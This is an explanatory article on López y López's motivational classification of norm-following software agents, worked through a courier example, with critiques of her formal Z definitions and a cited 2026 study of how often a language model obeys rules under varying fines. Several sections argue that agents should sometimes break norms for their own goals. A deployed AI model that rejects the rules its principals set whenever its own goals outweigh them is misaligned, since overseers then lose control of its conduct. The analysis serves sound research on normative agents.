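# Why artificial agents comply with or break norms: classifications by motivation

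## Norms, goals and motivations in a software agent

A software agent is a computer program that acts on someone's behalf without instructions at every step. It may bid in an auction, search a private database or route a delivery van, usually among agents that serve other people. In research on such programs, a norm is a rule that specifies what certain agents should bring about in certain circumstances, and it may carry punishments and rewards. Traffic regulations, contract terms and the house rules of an online market are examples.

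Most programs follow rules because their programmers gave them no alternative. Around 2002 the computer scientists Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno described agents that weigh each norm against their own goals and may reject it, and classified these agents by what determines their decision. They called an agent that obeys every norm "social" and one that refuses every norm "rebellious". Others respond to punishments, rewards or what their neighbours do. The motive matters even when the behaviour is the same. Two courier agents may both pull over for an ambulance, one because it obeys all rules and the other to avoid a fine, but only the first would still pull over if the fine were abolished.

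### Why a program should be able to disobey

Engineers can program an artificial system never to violate a norm, which is impossible with people, as Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen note in their introduction to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (SSAISB, 2005). Early work on norms for agents took this approach. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz treated norms as "social laws", which López y López (2003) describes as pairs of an action and a condition in *Social Power and Norms*, the doctoral thesis that most of what follows draws on. Whenever the condition holds, the action is removed from the agent's options. The agent plans with the remaining actions, so it cannot break the law, and no authority or penalty is needed.

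Briggs and Cook loosened this a little. They ranked several sets of laws from strict to lenient, and their agent plans under the strictest set, moving to the next only when it can find no plan that reaches its goal. The agent incurs no penalty for relaxing laws, and López y López objects that the model does not account for the consequences. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa had made a related complaint in 1993, in a passage reprinted in the SSAISB volume. They wrote that specifications of computer systems mostly ruled out illegal behaviour, and so could not state what should happen when it occurred anyway.

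A theory in which agents cannot violate norms may be adequate when one team builds every agent. It is inadequate for what this literature calls an open society, a system whose members come from different designers, pursue different interests and may not know or trust one another. Electronic markets and virtual organisations are the usual examples. The operator of such a market can publish norms but cannot remove the forbidden actions from each trader's code, so some traders will break the rules.

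López y López argues that designers should sometimes want their own agents to break norms. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, bases this argument on three kinds of conflict: an agent's own goal can conflict with a norm, the norms of one society can conflict with each other, and an agent that belongs to two societies can have incompatible obligations to them. López y López's thesis gives the example of a robotic lawnmower with a norm to keep away from lakes, which protects the machine. If the lawnmower can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake, it should veer.

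The lawnmower example is less decisive than it looks, because the designer could have written the child into the norm as an exception. It works only if designers cannot foresee every exception, which is easy to believe of an open society. A more general objection is that norms exist to prevent conflicts between agents, so agents free to break them will bring the conflicts back. López y López accepts this, but answers that norms also cause some conflicts. An agent that cannot obey two norms at once may even be useful evidence of bad system design. She also grants that agents that always obey remain the right choice where a system needs total control.

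To decide whether to follow a norm, an agent needs to represent it in a form it can compare with its other goals. In the 1990s, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi treated norms as mental objects. In their account, an agent that receives a norm forms a belief that something is obligatory, and that belief can give rise to a new goal. They also separated accepting a norm from conforming to it, and listed factors that might affect whether an agent violates one: the likelihood and severity of punishment, the importance of the competing goal, the value of being a good citizen, guilt, and damage to the common interest. López y López found this account more intuitive than formal. It named the factors without describing how an agent should use them to reach a decision.

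Most existing formal decision rules compared how bad obeying would be for the agent with how bad the punishment would be. López y López objects that each rule fits only one kind of agent. A rule that makes an agent obey whenever punishment would be worse than obeying cannot describe an agent that obeys for obedience's sake, refuses on principle, or obeys to return a favour. The rules also left out how the decision affects the agent's other goals. *Constraining autonomy through norms* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2002) replaced the single rule with a set of strategies centred on the agent's motivations.

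### Goals, motivations and importance

The strategies are built on Luck and d'Inverno's SMART framework (roughly, "structured and modular agents and relationship types"), which defines agents in layers. An attribute is a feature of the world that an agent can perceive, and anything with attributes is an entity. An entity that can act is an object, an object with goals is an agent, and an agent with motivations is an autonomous agent. For example, a parcel is an entity and a conveyor belt is an object. A belt with the goal of clearing the warehouse by six is an agent, but not an autonomous one, because it has no preferences of its own about whether clearing the warehouse matters.

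A goal is a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about. Formally, it is a non-empty set of attributes, such as the parcel being at the address and the time being before noon, and the agent has satisfied it when those attributes follow logically from the current state of the world. A motivation is a standing desire or preference that makes some of the agent's goals matter more than others. Unlike a goal, it is not a state that can be reached, so a courier who cares about punctuality still does after delivering a parcel on time. The formal model represents a motivation as a name and a number for its intensity, which rises and falls with the agent's beliefs, so the program does not need to feel anything.

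Importance is the number an agent assigns to a set of goals given its current motivations. In her thesis, López y López computes it in two steps. A single goal is as important as the strongest motivation behind it, so if the motivations for noon delivery are punctuality, at intensity 8, and a liking for commissions, at intensity 6, its importance is 8. A set of goals is then as important as its most important member. She mentions that the numbers could be added instead, and says either method suits her purposes because she only needs a way to compare two sets. López y López and colleagues assume that a function from motivations and goals to a number exists, but treat how to compute it as outside their scope.

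The choice between the two methods matters because they can rank the same pair of sets in opposite orders. The worked example at the end of this section adds importances, but this is an assumption of the example, not part of the theory.

### What a norm contains

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, complain that the field had no canonical model of a norm. Most earlier models recorded what someone must do, who must do it and sometimes for whom. López y López thought that too little for an agent that has to make up its mind, and she gave a norm seven parts. One of her examples is a British local tax, which everyone must pay in November except full-time students:

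| Part | What it holds | In the tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative goals | The states of affairs that the norm requires | The tax is paid |
| Addressees | The agents who must bring them about | Everyone over 18 |
| Beneficiaries | The agents who may gain | The city council |
| Context | The circumstances in which the norm applies | November each year |
| Exceptions | Circumstances that excuse an addressee | Being a full-time student |
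| Punishments | What may follow a violation | A fine of up to £100 |
| Rewards | What may follow compliance | None |

The first two parts and the context can never be empty, since a norm that requires nothing, binds nobody or never applies would be pointless. The other parts can be empty. The context and the exceptions may not overlap, and nothing may be both a punishment and a reward. López y López calls a norm with neither punishments nor rewards a social code, and her example is the custom of giving elderly people priority for seats on a bus.

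She deliberately departs from models such as social laws by stating what a norm requires as a goal rather than an action, so the agent can choose its own means. Prohibitions need no separate treatment because a prohibition is a goal to prevent some state. For example, a family rule that children must be home by nine also forbids them to be out after nine.

Punishments and rewards are also goals, but somebody else is responsible for achieving them. Not paying the tax triggers a second norm, which is addressed to an official and has the normative goal that the offender pays the fine. The official is also an agent and could in principle neglect this duty, so norms to punish lax officials can be added indefinitely. López y López leaves it to whoever writes the norms to decide where to stop.

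### Hindering, benefiting and conflict

To judge a norm by its own goals, an agent must work out how the norm affects them. The thesis defines these effects through subgoals, which are steps towards a goal, as buying a plane ticket is a step towards a holiday. One goal benefits another if it is a subgoal of it, and hinders another if it conflicts with any of the other's subgoals. Every goal counts as a subgoal of itself, so a goal also hinders any goal it directly contradicts.

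The thesis formally defines two goals as conflicting whenever reaching the first does not logically guarantee the second. Read literally, this would make almost any two unrelated goals conflict. Its examples show that the intended meaning is narrower, covering only states that cannot hold at the same time, such as being inside a room and being outside it, or cleaning one room and watching television in another.

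Here, a punishment or a normative goal hinders an agent's goal if it prevents the agent from achieving that goal, and a reward benefits a goal if it helps the agent achieve it. A norm is conflicting if its normative goals hinder at least one of the agent's current goals, and non-conflicting otherwise.

Punishments and rewards influence an agent only if they affect one of its goals. López y López gives the example of a mother who promises her son a spinach pie if he tidies his room. The boy dislikes spinach, so the offer gives him no reason to tidy. Likewise, a threat of social exclusion does not motivate someone with no interest in society.

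Three numbers sum up what an agent has at stake in a norm. Write G for its current goals.

- H is the importance of those goals in G that complying would hinder.
- P is the importance of those goals in G that the punishment would hinder.
- W is the importance of those goals in G that the reward would benefit.

As long as every goal has some importance, H is above zero exactly when the norm is a conflicting one.

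### Adoption and compliance

An agent adopts a norm when it accepts the norm as its own responsibility, and complies when it later decides to fulfil the norm in a given case. Someone who joins a library and keeps a book too long has adopted the norm about due dates but failed to comply with it. A passer-by who never joined has neither adopted the norm nor failed to comply with it.

López y López and colleagues set four conditions for adopting a norm. The agent must recognise that the norm is addressed to it, it must not have adopted the norm already, the norm must come from a recognised authority, and the agent must have a reason to stay in the society concerned. Usually the reason is that the goals the society helps with are at least as important to the agent as the goals its duties hinder. For example, an agent accepts confidentiality and copyright rules so that it can search a private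 database. But an agent may also stay when this is no longer true, because it has promises to keep, owes another member a favour, belongs to a group of friends who need it, or faces a threat if it leaves. On authority, the thesis requires only that the issuer have power over the agent, so a gang of robbers can adopt its leader's orders whether or not they are legitimate.

An agent that has adopted a norm may still not comply with it. The norm becomes active only when the agent believes that the norm's context holds, and if an exception also holds, the agent need not comply. Otherwise the agent deliberates and either intends to fulfil the norm or rejects it. The rule it uses to decide is its strategy. López y López lets an agent use one strategy for conflicting norms and another for non-conflicting norms, and defines an agent type by that pair of strategies.

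After deciding which norms to accept, the agent revises its goals. It adds the normative goals of the accepted norms and removes any goals they hinder. It also removes any goal that a reward benefits, since somebody else will now see to it. For each rejected norm, it removes the goals that the punishment hinders, which is how López y López makes it accept the consequences.

This bookkeeping makes some major simplifications. One is that punishments and rewards always arrive. This assumption is explicit and keeps the model simple, although the thesis notes elsewhere that officials have limited perception and may fail to notice an offence. Another is that effects on goals are all or nothing. López y López says that a hindered goal may still be reachable by another route, yet the revision deletes it. A reward that merely helps with a goal also removes that goal from the list, as if it had been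 achieved. A small fine and a ruinous one count equally if both affect the budget, because the calculation uses the importance of the budget, not the size of the fine.

### A courier and five norms

Suppose an autonomous courier works in a city and has adopted all the norms of the city's delivery network. It currently has three goals: to deliver its parcel by noon (importance 8), stay within its budget (5), and keep a good customer rating (4). Punishments and rewards are certain.

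Five norms apply to the courier. N1 requires couriers to give way to medical carriers. Waiting would make the courier miss the noon delivery, and the fine for pushing ahead would exceed its budget. N2 requires couriers to log every stop, which interferes with none of the courier's goals. Those who do not log lose access to a drivers' lounge, which this courier never uses, and those who do get priority at the loading bay, which helps with the noon delivery. Under N3, couriers should report fallen parcels. There is no punishment or reward, so N3 is a social code in López y López's sense. N4 requires couriers to take the long route during school hours. The detour would make the courier miss the noon delivery, ignoring the norm brings a fine, and following it earns a commendation that helps the courier's rating. N5 requires couriers to refuse late changes to an order. Refusing annoys customers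 and hurts the courier's rating, while accepting a change brings a fine.

| Norm | Complying hinders | Punishment hinders | Reward benefits | H | P | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: give way to medical carriers | noon delivery | budget | no reward | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| N2: log every stop | nothing | nothing | noon delivery | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| N3: report fallen parcels | nothing | no punishment | no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
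| N4: take the long route in school hours | noon delivery | budget | rating | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| N5: refuse late changes to orders | rating | budget | no reward | 4 | 5 | 0 |

N1, N4 and N5 are conflicting norms for this courier, and N2 and N3 are not. A courier with different goals would classify them differently, and so would this one if its motivations changed. The courier faces each norm separately, with all three goals intact. Otherwise, a courier that gave way to N1 would already have dropped its goal of noon delivery, and the long route under N4 would then hinder none of its goals.

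N2 has an 8 in the last column because the accounting is all-or-nothing. Loading priority may save the courier only a few minutes, but the model assigns it the full importance of arriving by noon.

No entry in the table depends on whether importances add up, because each column involves at most one goal at a time. It matters when an agent considers the punishment and the reward of N4 together. Budget is worth 5 and rating is worth 4. Under the thesis's rule, the pair is worth 5, which is less than the 8 for delivering by noon. Under addition, it is worth 9, which is more than 8.

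## Social, fearful, greedy and rebellious agents

Four of the nine strategies in López y López's thesis do not use H, P or W. She calls them simple because an agent following one considers few or no parts of a norm and never works out how complying would affect its goals. A social agent accepts every norm, a rebellious agent accepts none, a fearful agent accepts a norm only if it carries some punishment, and a greedy agent only if it carries some reward. The other five strategies need more information. For example, pressured and opportunistic agents weigh their goals, and imitators watch what others do.

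### What each strategy checks

The thesis states its strategies in Z, a specification language that combines set theory with first-order logic. The main unit of Z is the schema, a named box that lists variables and the conditions they must satisfy. One schema describes accepting a norm, which adds it to the set of norms the agent intends to fulfil, and another describes rejecting a norm, which adds it to a set of rejected norms. Both apply only to active norms, and only when no exception excuses the agent. Each strategy adds a condition to one or both of these schemas.

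In the table, punishments(n) and rewards(n) are the sets of punishments and rewards that norm n carries, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Strategy | Accepts norm n when | Rejects norm n when |
|---|---|---|
| Social | always | never |
| Fearful | punishments(n) ≠ ∅ | punishments(n) = ∅ |
| Greedy | rewards(n) ≠ ∅ | rewards(n) = ∅ |
| Rebellious | never | always |

López y López uses a separate schema for agents that reject a norm because they fall under one of its exceptions, which distinguishes excused agents from disobedient ones. A full-time student who does not pay the local tax, for example, does not count as rebellious. However, excused and refused norms end up in the same set, and when the agent later revises its goals, it deletes every goal that the punishment for a rejected norm would hinder. Read literally, this means the student gives up any goal that a fine for not paying would hinder,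 even though the student will not be fined.

Knowing which norms carry a punishment or a reward is enough to apply the four strategies to the courier's norms. C means comply and R means reject.

| Norm | Punishment | Reward | Social | Fearful | Greedy | Rebellious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: give way to medical carriers | fine | none | C | C | R | R |
| N2: log every stop | loss of lounge | loading priority | C | C | C | R |
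| N3: report fallen parcels | none | none | C | R | R | R |
| N4: take the long route in school hours | fine | commendation | C | C | C | R |
| N5: refuse late changes to orders | fine | none | C | C | R | R |

The fearful and greedy columns follow a distinction made three chapters earlier in the thesis, where López y López defines an obligation as a norm that carries punishments and a social commitment as one that carries rewards. A fearful agent thus keeps all its obligations, and a greedy agent keeps all its social commitments. N2 and N4 are both obligations and social commitments. Only the social agent complies with N3, the social code. López y López says that agents follow social codes as ends in themselves, out of sympathy for others or to show that they conform.

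She also notes that social agents are never punished and collect every reward, though they sacrifice any goals the norms hinder. But fearful agents are never punished either, because they reject only norms that carry no punishment, and greedy agents collect as many rewards as social agents. An agent that accepted every norm carrying a punishment or reward would differ from a social agent only over social codes, which carry neither.

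### Empty threats and useless rewards

The fearful courier logs every stop under N2 because the norm carries a punishment, even though that punishment, losing access to a lounge it never uses, would hinder none of its goals. Similarly, a greedy courier would miss its noon delivery to earn the commendation under N4 even if it did not care about its rating and the commendation were therefore worth nothing to it.

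López y López openly accepts both results, but they are hard to reconcile with her own point that punishments and rewards influence only agents whose goals they affect. If the boy who dislikes spinach were greedy in her sense, he would tidy his room for the pie.

The agents can decide poorly even when the punishment is real. Under N1 the fearful courier gives up a delivery worth 8 to protect a budget worth 5. Under N5 the greedy courier accepts late changes, which saves a rating worth 4 but loses the budget. If the network kept the loading priority in N2 but dropped the threat about the lounge, the fearful courier would stop logging, although logging has no drawback for it and the priority helps with its most important goal.

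Agents like this are also easy to manipulate. Anyone with the power to issue norms can make a fearful agent do anything by threatening a token penalty, or a greedy agent do anything by offering a token prize.

The simple checks take little computation, because the agent only has to see whether a list is empty. By contrast, to find out whether a punishment hinders a goal, an agent has to compare it with every step towards that goal. According to the thesis, the underlying problem, deciding whether one state of the world follows logically from another, is computationally intractable. The simple checks save only part of the work, because even a fearful agent must work out whether the norm's context and exceptions hold. Treating all punishments as harmful might also be sensible for a newcomer that cannot yet predict what a punishment would do to it.

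Results for a current model give a rough idea of how crude the check is. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often language models comply with a rule when its wording and the size of the fine vary. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, always complied when the rule was worded as an imperative, with or without a fine. When the wording left compliance to its discretion, it never complied without a fine, complied 74% of the time with a small one, and always complied with a medium or large one. (The paper gives 25 runs per condition, which cannot produce 74%, so that figure either pools more runs or is an error.) A fearful agent would have gone from 0 to 100% at the smallest fine. The model came fairly close to that under the discretionary wording, but looked like a social agent under the imperative one. None of the four simple strategies takes the wording of a norm into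 account.

### Two senses of "motivation"

The thesis introduces the fearful strategy by remarking that fear of punishment might be a motivation to fulfil norms, and then describes greed as another. It uses "motivation" in the everyday sense of any reason for acting. The SMART framework uses the word more narrowly, for the standing desires that give an agent's goals their importance. Luck and d'Inverno also connect motivations to goals in *Autonomy*, where an autonomous agent generates its own goals from higher-level motivations instead of adopting them from other agents.

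In the narrow sense, a fearful agent need not be motivated by fear, because the definition only tests whether a set belonging to the norm is empty. The courier could dread fines or be indifferent to them, and it would still comply with everything except N3. Two fearful couriers with opposite goals will agree about every norm that addresses them both. The same is true of the other three types. The Z schemas presuppose an autonomous agent, which by definition has motivations, but they don't use those motivations. The conveyor belt that had a goal and no preferences could follow the fearful strategy just as well.

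Motivations still matter at an earlier stage, when an agent decides whether to join a society or stay in it. A fearful courier that stopped caring about deliveries might leave the network, and its norms would then no longer concern the courier. An agent's motivations make no difference among the norms it has adopted.

López y López gives her best answer just before she defines the social strategy, where she describes an agent that is strongly motivated by its social concerns and puts its social responsibility above any of its personal goals. Suppose the courier has a motivation called social concern with an intensity of 9, and its most important personal goal has an importance of 8. What it loses by complying with a norm then always matters less to it than its duty, so it complies with all five. On this reading the social strategy is a shortcut. The agent could compare its social concern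 with H for every norm, but the result would always be the same, so it skips the comparison. The other types could be explained in the same way, by a dread of punishment, a love of prizes or a dislike of taking orders, though her descriptions of them do not go that far.

The answer depends on how importances combine. Under the thesis's rule, a set of goals is only as important as its most important goal, so a concern that outranks each goal also outranks any set of them. If importances were added instead, the noon delivery and the budget would have a combined importance of 13, and a social concern of 9 would not outweigh them if a norm hindered both.

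A bigger difficulty is that the intensities in SMART change with the agent's beliefs. If the courier's social concern dropped to 6, it should stop giving way to medical carriers, where its loss is 8, but keep refusing late changes, where its loss is 4. Under the formal definition, a social agent would keep doing both. The type would depend on motivation only if the definition included a condition on the strength of the agent's social concern, and López y López states that condition only in the accompanying prose.

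López y López is not consistent about whether these agents belong to her project. In the abstract of her thesis, she promises agents that comply with norms "not as an end" but after deliberating about their goals and motivations. In a later chapter, she describes social agents as complying with norms as an end and rebellious agents as rejecting them as an end. The most natural reading is that the two types are limiting cases. She says they represent extreme behaviours, and she wants her model to cover earlier models, such as Conte and Castelfranchi's comparison between agents that always comply and agents that comply only when it benefits them.

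The formal conditions even allow agents whose behaviour no motive would explain. A designer could combine the rebellious strategy for non-conflicting norms with the social strategy for conflicting ones. The resulting courier would reject N2 and N3 and comply with N1, N4 and N5, so it would comply only when doing so hindered its own goals. López y López calls such agents nonsensical and leaves them out of her experiments. That judgement rests on an idea of what could motivate an agent, not on the formal conditions.

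### Rebellion and competing goals

A courier that pushes past a medical carrier because it is late is putting its own goals first, and it would give way if it had time to spare. A rebellious courier would refuse even then. The difference is clearest with N2 and N3, because following them does not disadvantage the courier. The late courier has no reason to reject either norm, but the rebellious one rejects both, even though rejecting N2 means losing the loading priority that would help it arrive by noon.

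López y López also defines an agent that is social about non-conflicting norms and rebellious about conflicting ones. As a courier, it would comply with N2 and N3 and reject the other three. This rebellion is mild, because the agent rejects a norm only when one of its goals is at stake. Its behaviour still differs from ordinary self-interest, since no punishment can make it comply with a conflicting norm. For example, it rejects N5 to protect a rating worth 4, although the fine costs it a budget worth 5.

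Rejecting a norm is also different from acting against it. An agent that rejects a norm does not take on the norm's goal, but it keeps any goal of the same kind that it already had. A rebellious courier that already wants clear streets will still report fallen parcels. An agent that did the opposite of whatever norms required would be much easier to control, because an authority could require the opposite of what it wanted. The thesis's revision of goals is again too crude, because it applies the punishment for every rejected norm, including a norm that the agent satisfied anyway.

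The more recent *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides disobedience into four types by what the agent hopes to get from it. A driverless taxi that speeds to arrive sooner commits direct disobedience, but one that speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help has a justified exception. Activists practise civil disobedience when they openly break a platform's rule on explicit images to change it, and accept a ban. A car that always exceeds the limit to show that its owner can afford the fines is a troll.

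López y López's rebel fits none of these well. It wants no reform, offers no justification, and puts up with punishment rather than seeking it out as the troll does. Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure would still label both a quiet rebel and the taxi in a hurry as directly disobedient, because that is the default for any breach that does not qualify as something else.

### Social compliance and built-in obedience

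On the courier's five norms, a social agent behaves exactly like an agent whose programmer has removed every forbidden action. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes regimented enforcement, which prevents agents from violating norms, from regulated enforcement, which leaves violation possible and uses sanctions to discourage it. The agent without the forbidden actions is regimented in every environment, whereas the social agent could break a norm and accept the fine but chooses not to.

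The practical difference appears when norms change. López y López and colleagues note that agents that can adopt new norms need no prior knowledge of them, and can join or leave a society without any change to their internal design. A social courier sent to another city will follow that city's norms as soon as it joins the network there, whereas a courier with the first city's rules built in would keep following them until somebody rewrote its program. The social courier obeys every norm it has adopted, but it can decline to join a network or ignore an order from someone with no authority over it.

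Once it has adopted a norm, though, a social agent is as rigid as a hard-coded one. A social lawnmower with a norm to avoid lakes, but only a personal goal of not hitting children, would hit a child rather than enter a lake.

It also cannot handle two norms that contradict each other. Suppose the network adds a rule that couriers carrying medicines must take the shortest route, and the courier is carrying medicines during school hours. A social courier accepts both this rule and N4. The thesis requires that an agent's current goals never conflict with a norm it has accepted, and the courier breaches that requirement whichever route it pursues. Fearful and greedy agents can run into the same problem, but rebellious agents cannot.

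### An "and" that should be an "or"

The thesis's formal definition of a social agent appears to contain a slip. López y López writes the social strategy as two schemas, one for non-conflicting norms (NC) and one for conflicting norms (C), and joins them with the logical sign for "and":

SocialAgent = SocialNCComply ∧ SocialCComply

In Z, joining two schemas this way produces a schema that includes the conditions of both. SocialNCComply requires that the norm does not conflict with the agent's goals, and SocialCComply requires that it does. No norm can meet both conditions, and neither schema describes rejection, so an agent that matched the definition literally would neither accept nor reject any norm, including N1 to N5.

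The definition gives the expected result if "or" replaces "and", and the agent then complies with all five. López y López's prose makes clear that she meant "or", and she uses it correctly elsewhere, for instance to say that an imitating agent either complies with a norm or rejects it. The same fault is worse in the definition of the agent that is social about non-conflicting norms and rebellious about conflicting ones, because its two halves would also require the agent to accept and reject the same norm at once.

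The mistake is easy to make, because in ordinary English a social agent complies with non-conflicting norms and with conflicting ones. "And" would have been correct if each schema had been a conditional, such as "if the norm conflicts with a goal, accept it". López y López ran all her specifications through a type-checker for Z, but a type-checker only confirms that expressions combine the right kinds of object, so it does not detect a condition that nothing can satisfy.

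## Pressured, opportunistic and selfish agents

A pressured agent complies with a norm only if the punishment would hinder one of its own goals and that goal matters more to it than anything it would give up by complying. Unlike the fearful courier, a pressured courier would not log every stop just to keep access to a lounge it never uses. An opportunistic agent makes the same comparison with rewards instead of punishments, and a selfish agent complies if either comparison favours complying.

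López y López calls the pressured and opportunistic strategies "motivated" because both depend on how important the agent's goals are to it. Unlike the simple strategies, they use numbers for what the agent would lose by complying (H), lose through the punishment (P), and gain from the reward (W).

Both strategies apply the principle behind the spinach pie example, that a punishment or reward influences an agent only if it affects one of the agent's goals. López y López takes this principle from sociology.

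Her tax example shows why importance matters as well. Someone who wants a holiday abroad may find that paying tax leaves too little money for it. She says a careless agent would consider only the tax and the holiday, while a cautious agent would also consider that refusing to pay brings a fine on top of the tax, which could threaten its other goals.

### The pressured strategy

Under the pressured strategy, an agent complies with a non-conflicting norm if the punishment would hinder at least one of its goals, and otherwise rejects it. It complies with a conflicting norm if P is greater than H, and otherwise rejects it.

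The pressured courier rejects the two non-conflicting norms, N2 and N3, because losing the lounge hinders none of its goals and N3 carries no punishment. Under N1 and N4 it would lose the noon delivery (8) by complying and its budget (5) by refusing, so it refuses and pays the fines. It complies only with N5, because it loses a rating worth 4 by refusing late changes but would lose a budget worth 5 by accepting them. None of the five norms illustrates the remaining case, in which the norm hinders no goal but the punishment does. N2 would become such a case if the network replaced the threat about the lounge with a fine, and the courier would then start logging its stops.

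These decisions change with the agent's motivations, which the simple strategies ignore. If the courier came to care enough about its rating to value it at 6, it would start accepting late changes. Its decision about N1 would be harder to change. Even if the courier stopped caring about punctuality, it would still value the noon delivery at 6 because it likes commissions, so it would still push past medical carriers. It would give way only if both motivations fell below 5.

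Under the formula López y López and colleagues published in 2005, the agent rejects a conflicting norm when P and H are equal. The flowchart in the same paper shows both outcomes for equality, and the prose covers only "more important" and "less important". The formula is the better guide because it gives exactly one answer for each norm.

Ties matter because the thesis treats a set of goals as only as important as its most important member, so P can never exceed the importance of the agent's top goal. The courier's top goal is the noon delivery, which it would lose by giving way to medical carriers. Even if the network threatened its budget and rating and threatened to impound its van until the afternoon, P would only reach 8. That ties with the importance of the delivery, so the courier would refuse, as would any pressured agent told to give up its most important goal, whatever the punishment.

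This happens because of how importances combine, not because of the pressured strategy. If the importances were added, a threat to all three goals would have an importance of 17 and the courier would give way. Under the thesis's rule, a network that needs medical carriers to get through would have to physically block the other couriers or refuse to admit couriers with such priorities.

Frank Dignum and colleagues had earlier proposed agents that fulfil an obligation only if the punishment would be worse than complying. López y López says that her pressured strategy covers this rule, but it does so only roughly, because her model treats small and large fines the same if they hinder the same goals. Under Dignum's rule, the network could make couriers give way by raising the fine far enough. A pressured courier that has already given up its budget goal over a small fine will not react to a larger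 one unless the larger fine also hinders another goal.

### The opportunistic strategy

An opportunistic agent complies with a non-conflicting norm if the reward would benefit at least one of its goals, and otherwise rejects it. It complies with a conflicting norm if W is greater than H, and otherwise rejects it.

The opportunistic courier complies only with N2, because the loading priority helps with its noon delivery and logging its stops hinders none of its goals. It rejects N1, N3 and N5, which carry no rewards. It also rejects N4, because the commendation helps a rating worth 4 but the long route would make it miss a delivery worth 8. A greedy courier would take the long route for the same commendation. None of the five norms offers a reward that outweighs a goal the norm hinders, but N5 would if the network gave loading priority to couriers that refuse late changes. W for N5 would then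 be 8 and H would be 4, so the opportunistic courier would refuse the changes.

An opportunistic agent ignores punishments and a pressured agent ignores rewards, so both make bad decisions. The opportunistic courier accepts late changes under N5 to protect a rating worth 4, but loses a budget worth 5. The pressured courier does not log its stops, although logging would hinder none of its goals and would help it arrive by noon.

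### Why they reject harmless norms

The pressured and opportunistic couriers both reject N3, although reporting fallen parcels would hinder none of their goals. A tie between complying and not complying could just as well lead to compliance. López y López says that complying "does not make any sense" when the norm does not conflict with the agent's goals and the punishment affects none of them. Elsewhere in the thesis, she explains that handling norms takes extra computational effort, so an agent with its own goals needs some motive to comply.

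The strategies do not measure this effort, and H does not include it. It works as a tie-breaker, as if complying with any norm had a small drawback that could never outweigh a difference in importance. López y López and colleagues express importance in whole numbers, so counting half a point against complying with any norm would reproduce every decision in this section. The assumption is less arbitrary than it looks because it covers only effort that threatens none of the agent's goals. If reporting parcels took so long that the courier would miss its delivery, the norm would hinder a goal and H would reflect the effort.

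The case for rejecting harmless norms is weaker if complying itself benefits the agent. Suppose reporting fallen parcels keeps the courier's own route clear. None of the three numbers would include that benefit, because W includes only what the reward contributes. The courier might still report the parcels for its own reasons, but under the model it would reject the norm.

The pressured courier must work out how the punishment would affect its goals before it can decide not to follow a norm, even if the punishment turns out to be harmless. López y López thinks this work is manageable, because the agent compares its goals only with those in the norm, not with the goals of every other agent, and programmers can replace full logical inference with simple pattern-matching.

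### Selfish agents

A selfish agent combines the pressured and opportunistic strategies. The courier complies with N2 for the reward and with N5 to avoid the punishment, and rejects the other three norms.

The rule for selfish agents reduces to one comparison. A pressured agent complies when P > H, and an opportunistic agent complies when W > H. These inequalities also cover non-conflicting norms, because H is then zero and, provided every goal has some importance, P or W is above zero exactly when the punishment or reward affects a goal. An agent that complies when either inequality holds therefore complies when the larger of P and W exceeds H:

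max(P, W) > H

The thesis assigns all the affected goals taken together an importance equal to the larger of P and W, so the selfish agent could put them into one set and compare that set with what it would lose by complying. For N4, the courier compares 5 with 8 and rejects the norm, whereas an agent that added P and W would get 9 and comply.

The selfish agent's formal definition does not match this description. López y López writes in prose that selfish agents accept non-conflicting norms whose rewards benefit their goals, and also those whose punishments hinder their goals. In the formula she joins the two conditions with the logical "and":

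SelfishComplyNC = OpportunisticNCComply ∧ PressuredNCComply

A norm satisfies this formula only if its reward benefits a goal and its punishment hinders one. She uses "and" in the same way for conflicting norms, so the agent accepts them only if P and W both exceed H. She also joins the conditions for rejection with "and", correctly, because a selfish agent should reject a norm only when neither sanction gives it enough reason to comply. Under these formulas, the agent neither accepts nor rejects a norm when only one sanction justifies complying.

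N2 and N5 both fall into this gap, because N2 has a reward that matters but a punishment that does not, and N5 has a punishment that matters but no reward. The courier would reject N1, N3 and N4 as expected, but reach no decision about the only two norms that a selfish agent ought to follow. In a later chapter, López y López says that agents reject norms in all cases that her descriptions do not cover. If that default applied, the selfish courier would reject all five norms, as a rebellious one would.

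The complete definition also uses "and" to join its parts for conflicting and non-conflicting norms, the same slip as in her definition of a social agent. Correcting this does not fill the gap, because the gap is in each part.

Her prose is the better guide to what she meant. Besides the sentence about non-conflicting norms, she writes that a selfish agent fulfils a norm when its interests are "either threatened by punishments or benefits from rewards". She also says that selfish agents can represent Conte and Castelfranchi's rational deciders, which obey when obeying is worth more to them than disobeying. An agent that ignored a serious threat because no reward came with it could not represent these deciders. From here on, a selfish agent is one that complies if it would do so under either the pressured or the opportunistic strategy. Her list of simulated agents describes the type only as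 "Pressured & Opportunistic", so it is unclear from the list whether her program used "and" or "or".

### Types that are partly social

López y López also combines the motivated strategies with the simple ones. A social-selfish agent accepts every non-conflicting norm and is selfish about conflicting ones. A social-rebellious agent, the mild rebel described earlier, accepts every non-conflicting norm and rejects every conflicting one.

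| Type | Complies when | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | P > H | R | R | R | R | C |
| Opportunistic | W > H | R | C | R | R | R |
| Selfish | max(P, W) > H | R | C | R | R | C |
| Social-selfish | H = 0, or max(P, W) > H | R | C | C | R | C |
| Social-rebellious | H = 0 | R | C | C | R | R |

The selfish and social-selfish couriers differ only over N3. In general, the two types differ only on norms for which H, P and W are all zero, meaning harmless norms with no effective sanction. The social-selfish agent is social only in a limited sense, because it complies when doing so sacrifices none of its goals but gives up a goal for a norm only if a punishment or reward makes that worthwhile.

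The social-rebellious courier is the only one in the table that ignores both P and W. It resembles the careless taxpayer who thinks about the tax and the holiday but not the fine, if that taxpayer always chooses the holiday. The social-selfish courier makes the same choices except on N5, where it complies to avoid the fine.

### What happens to the agent's goals

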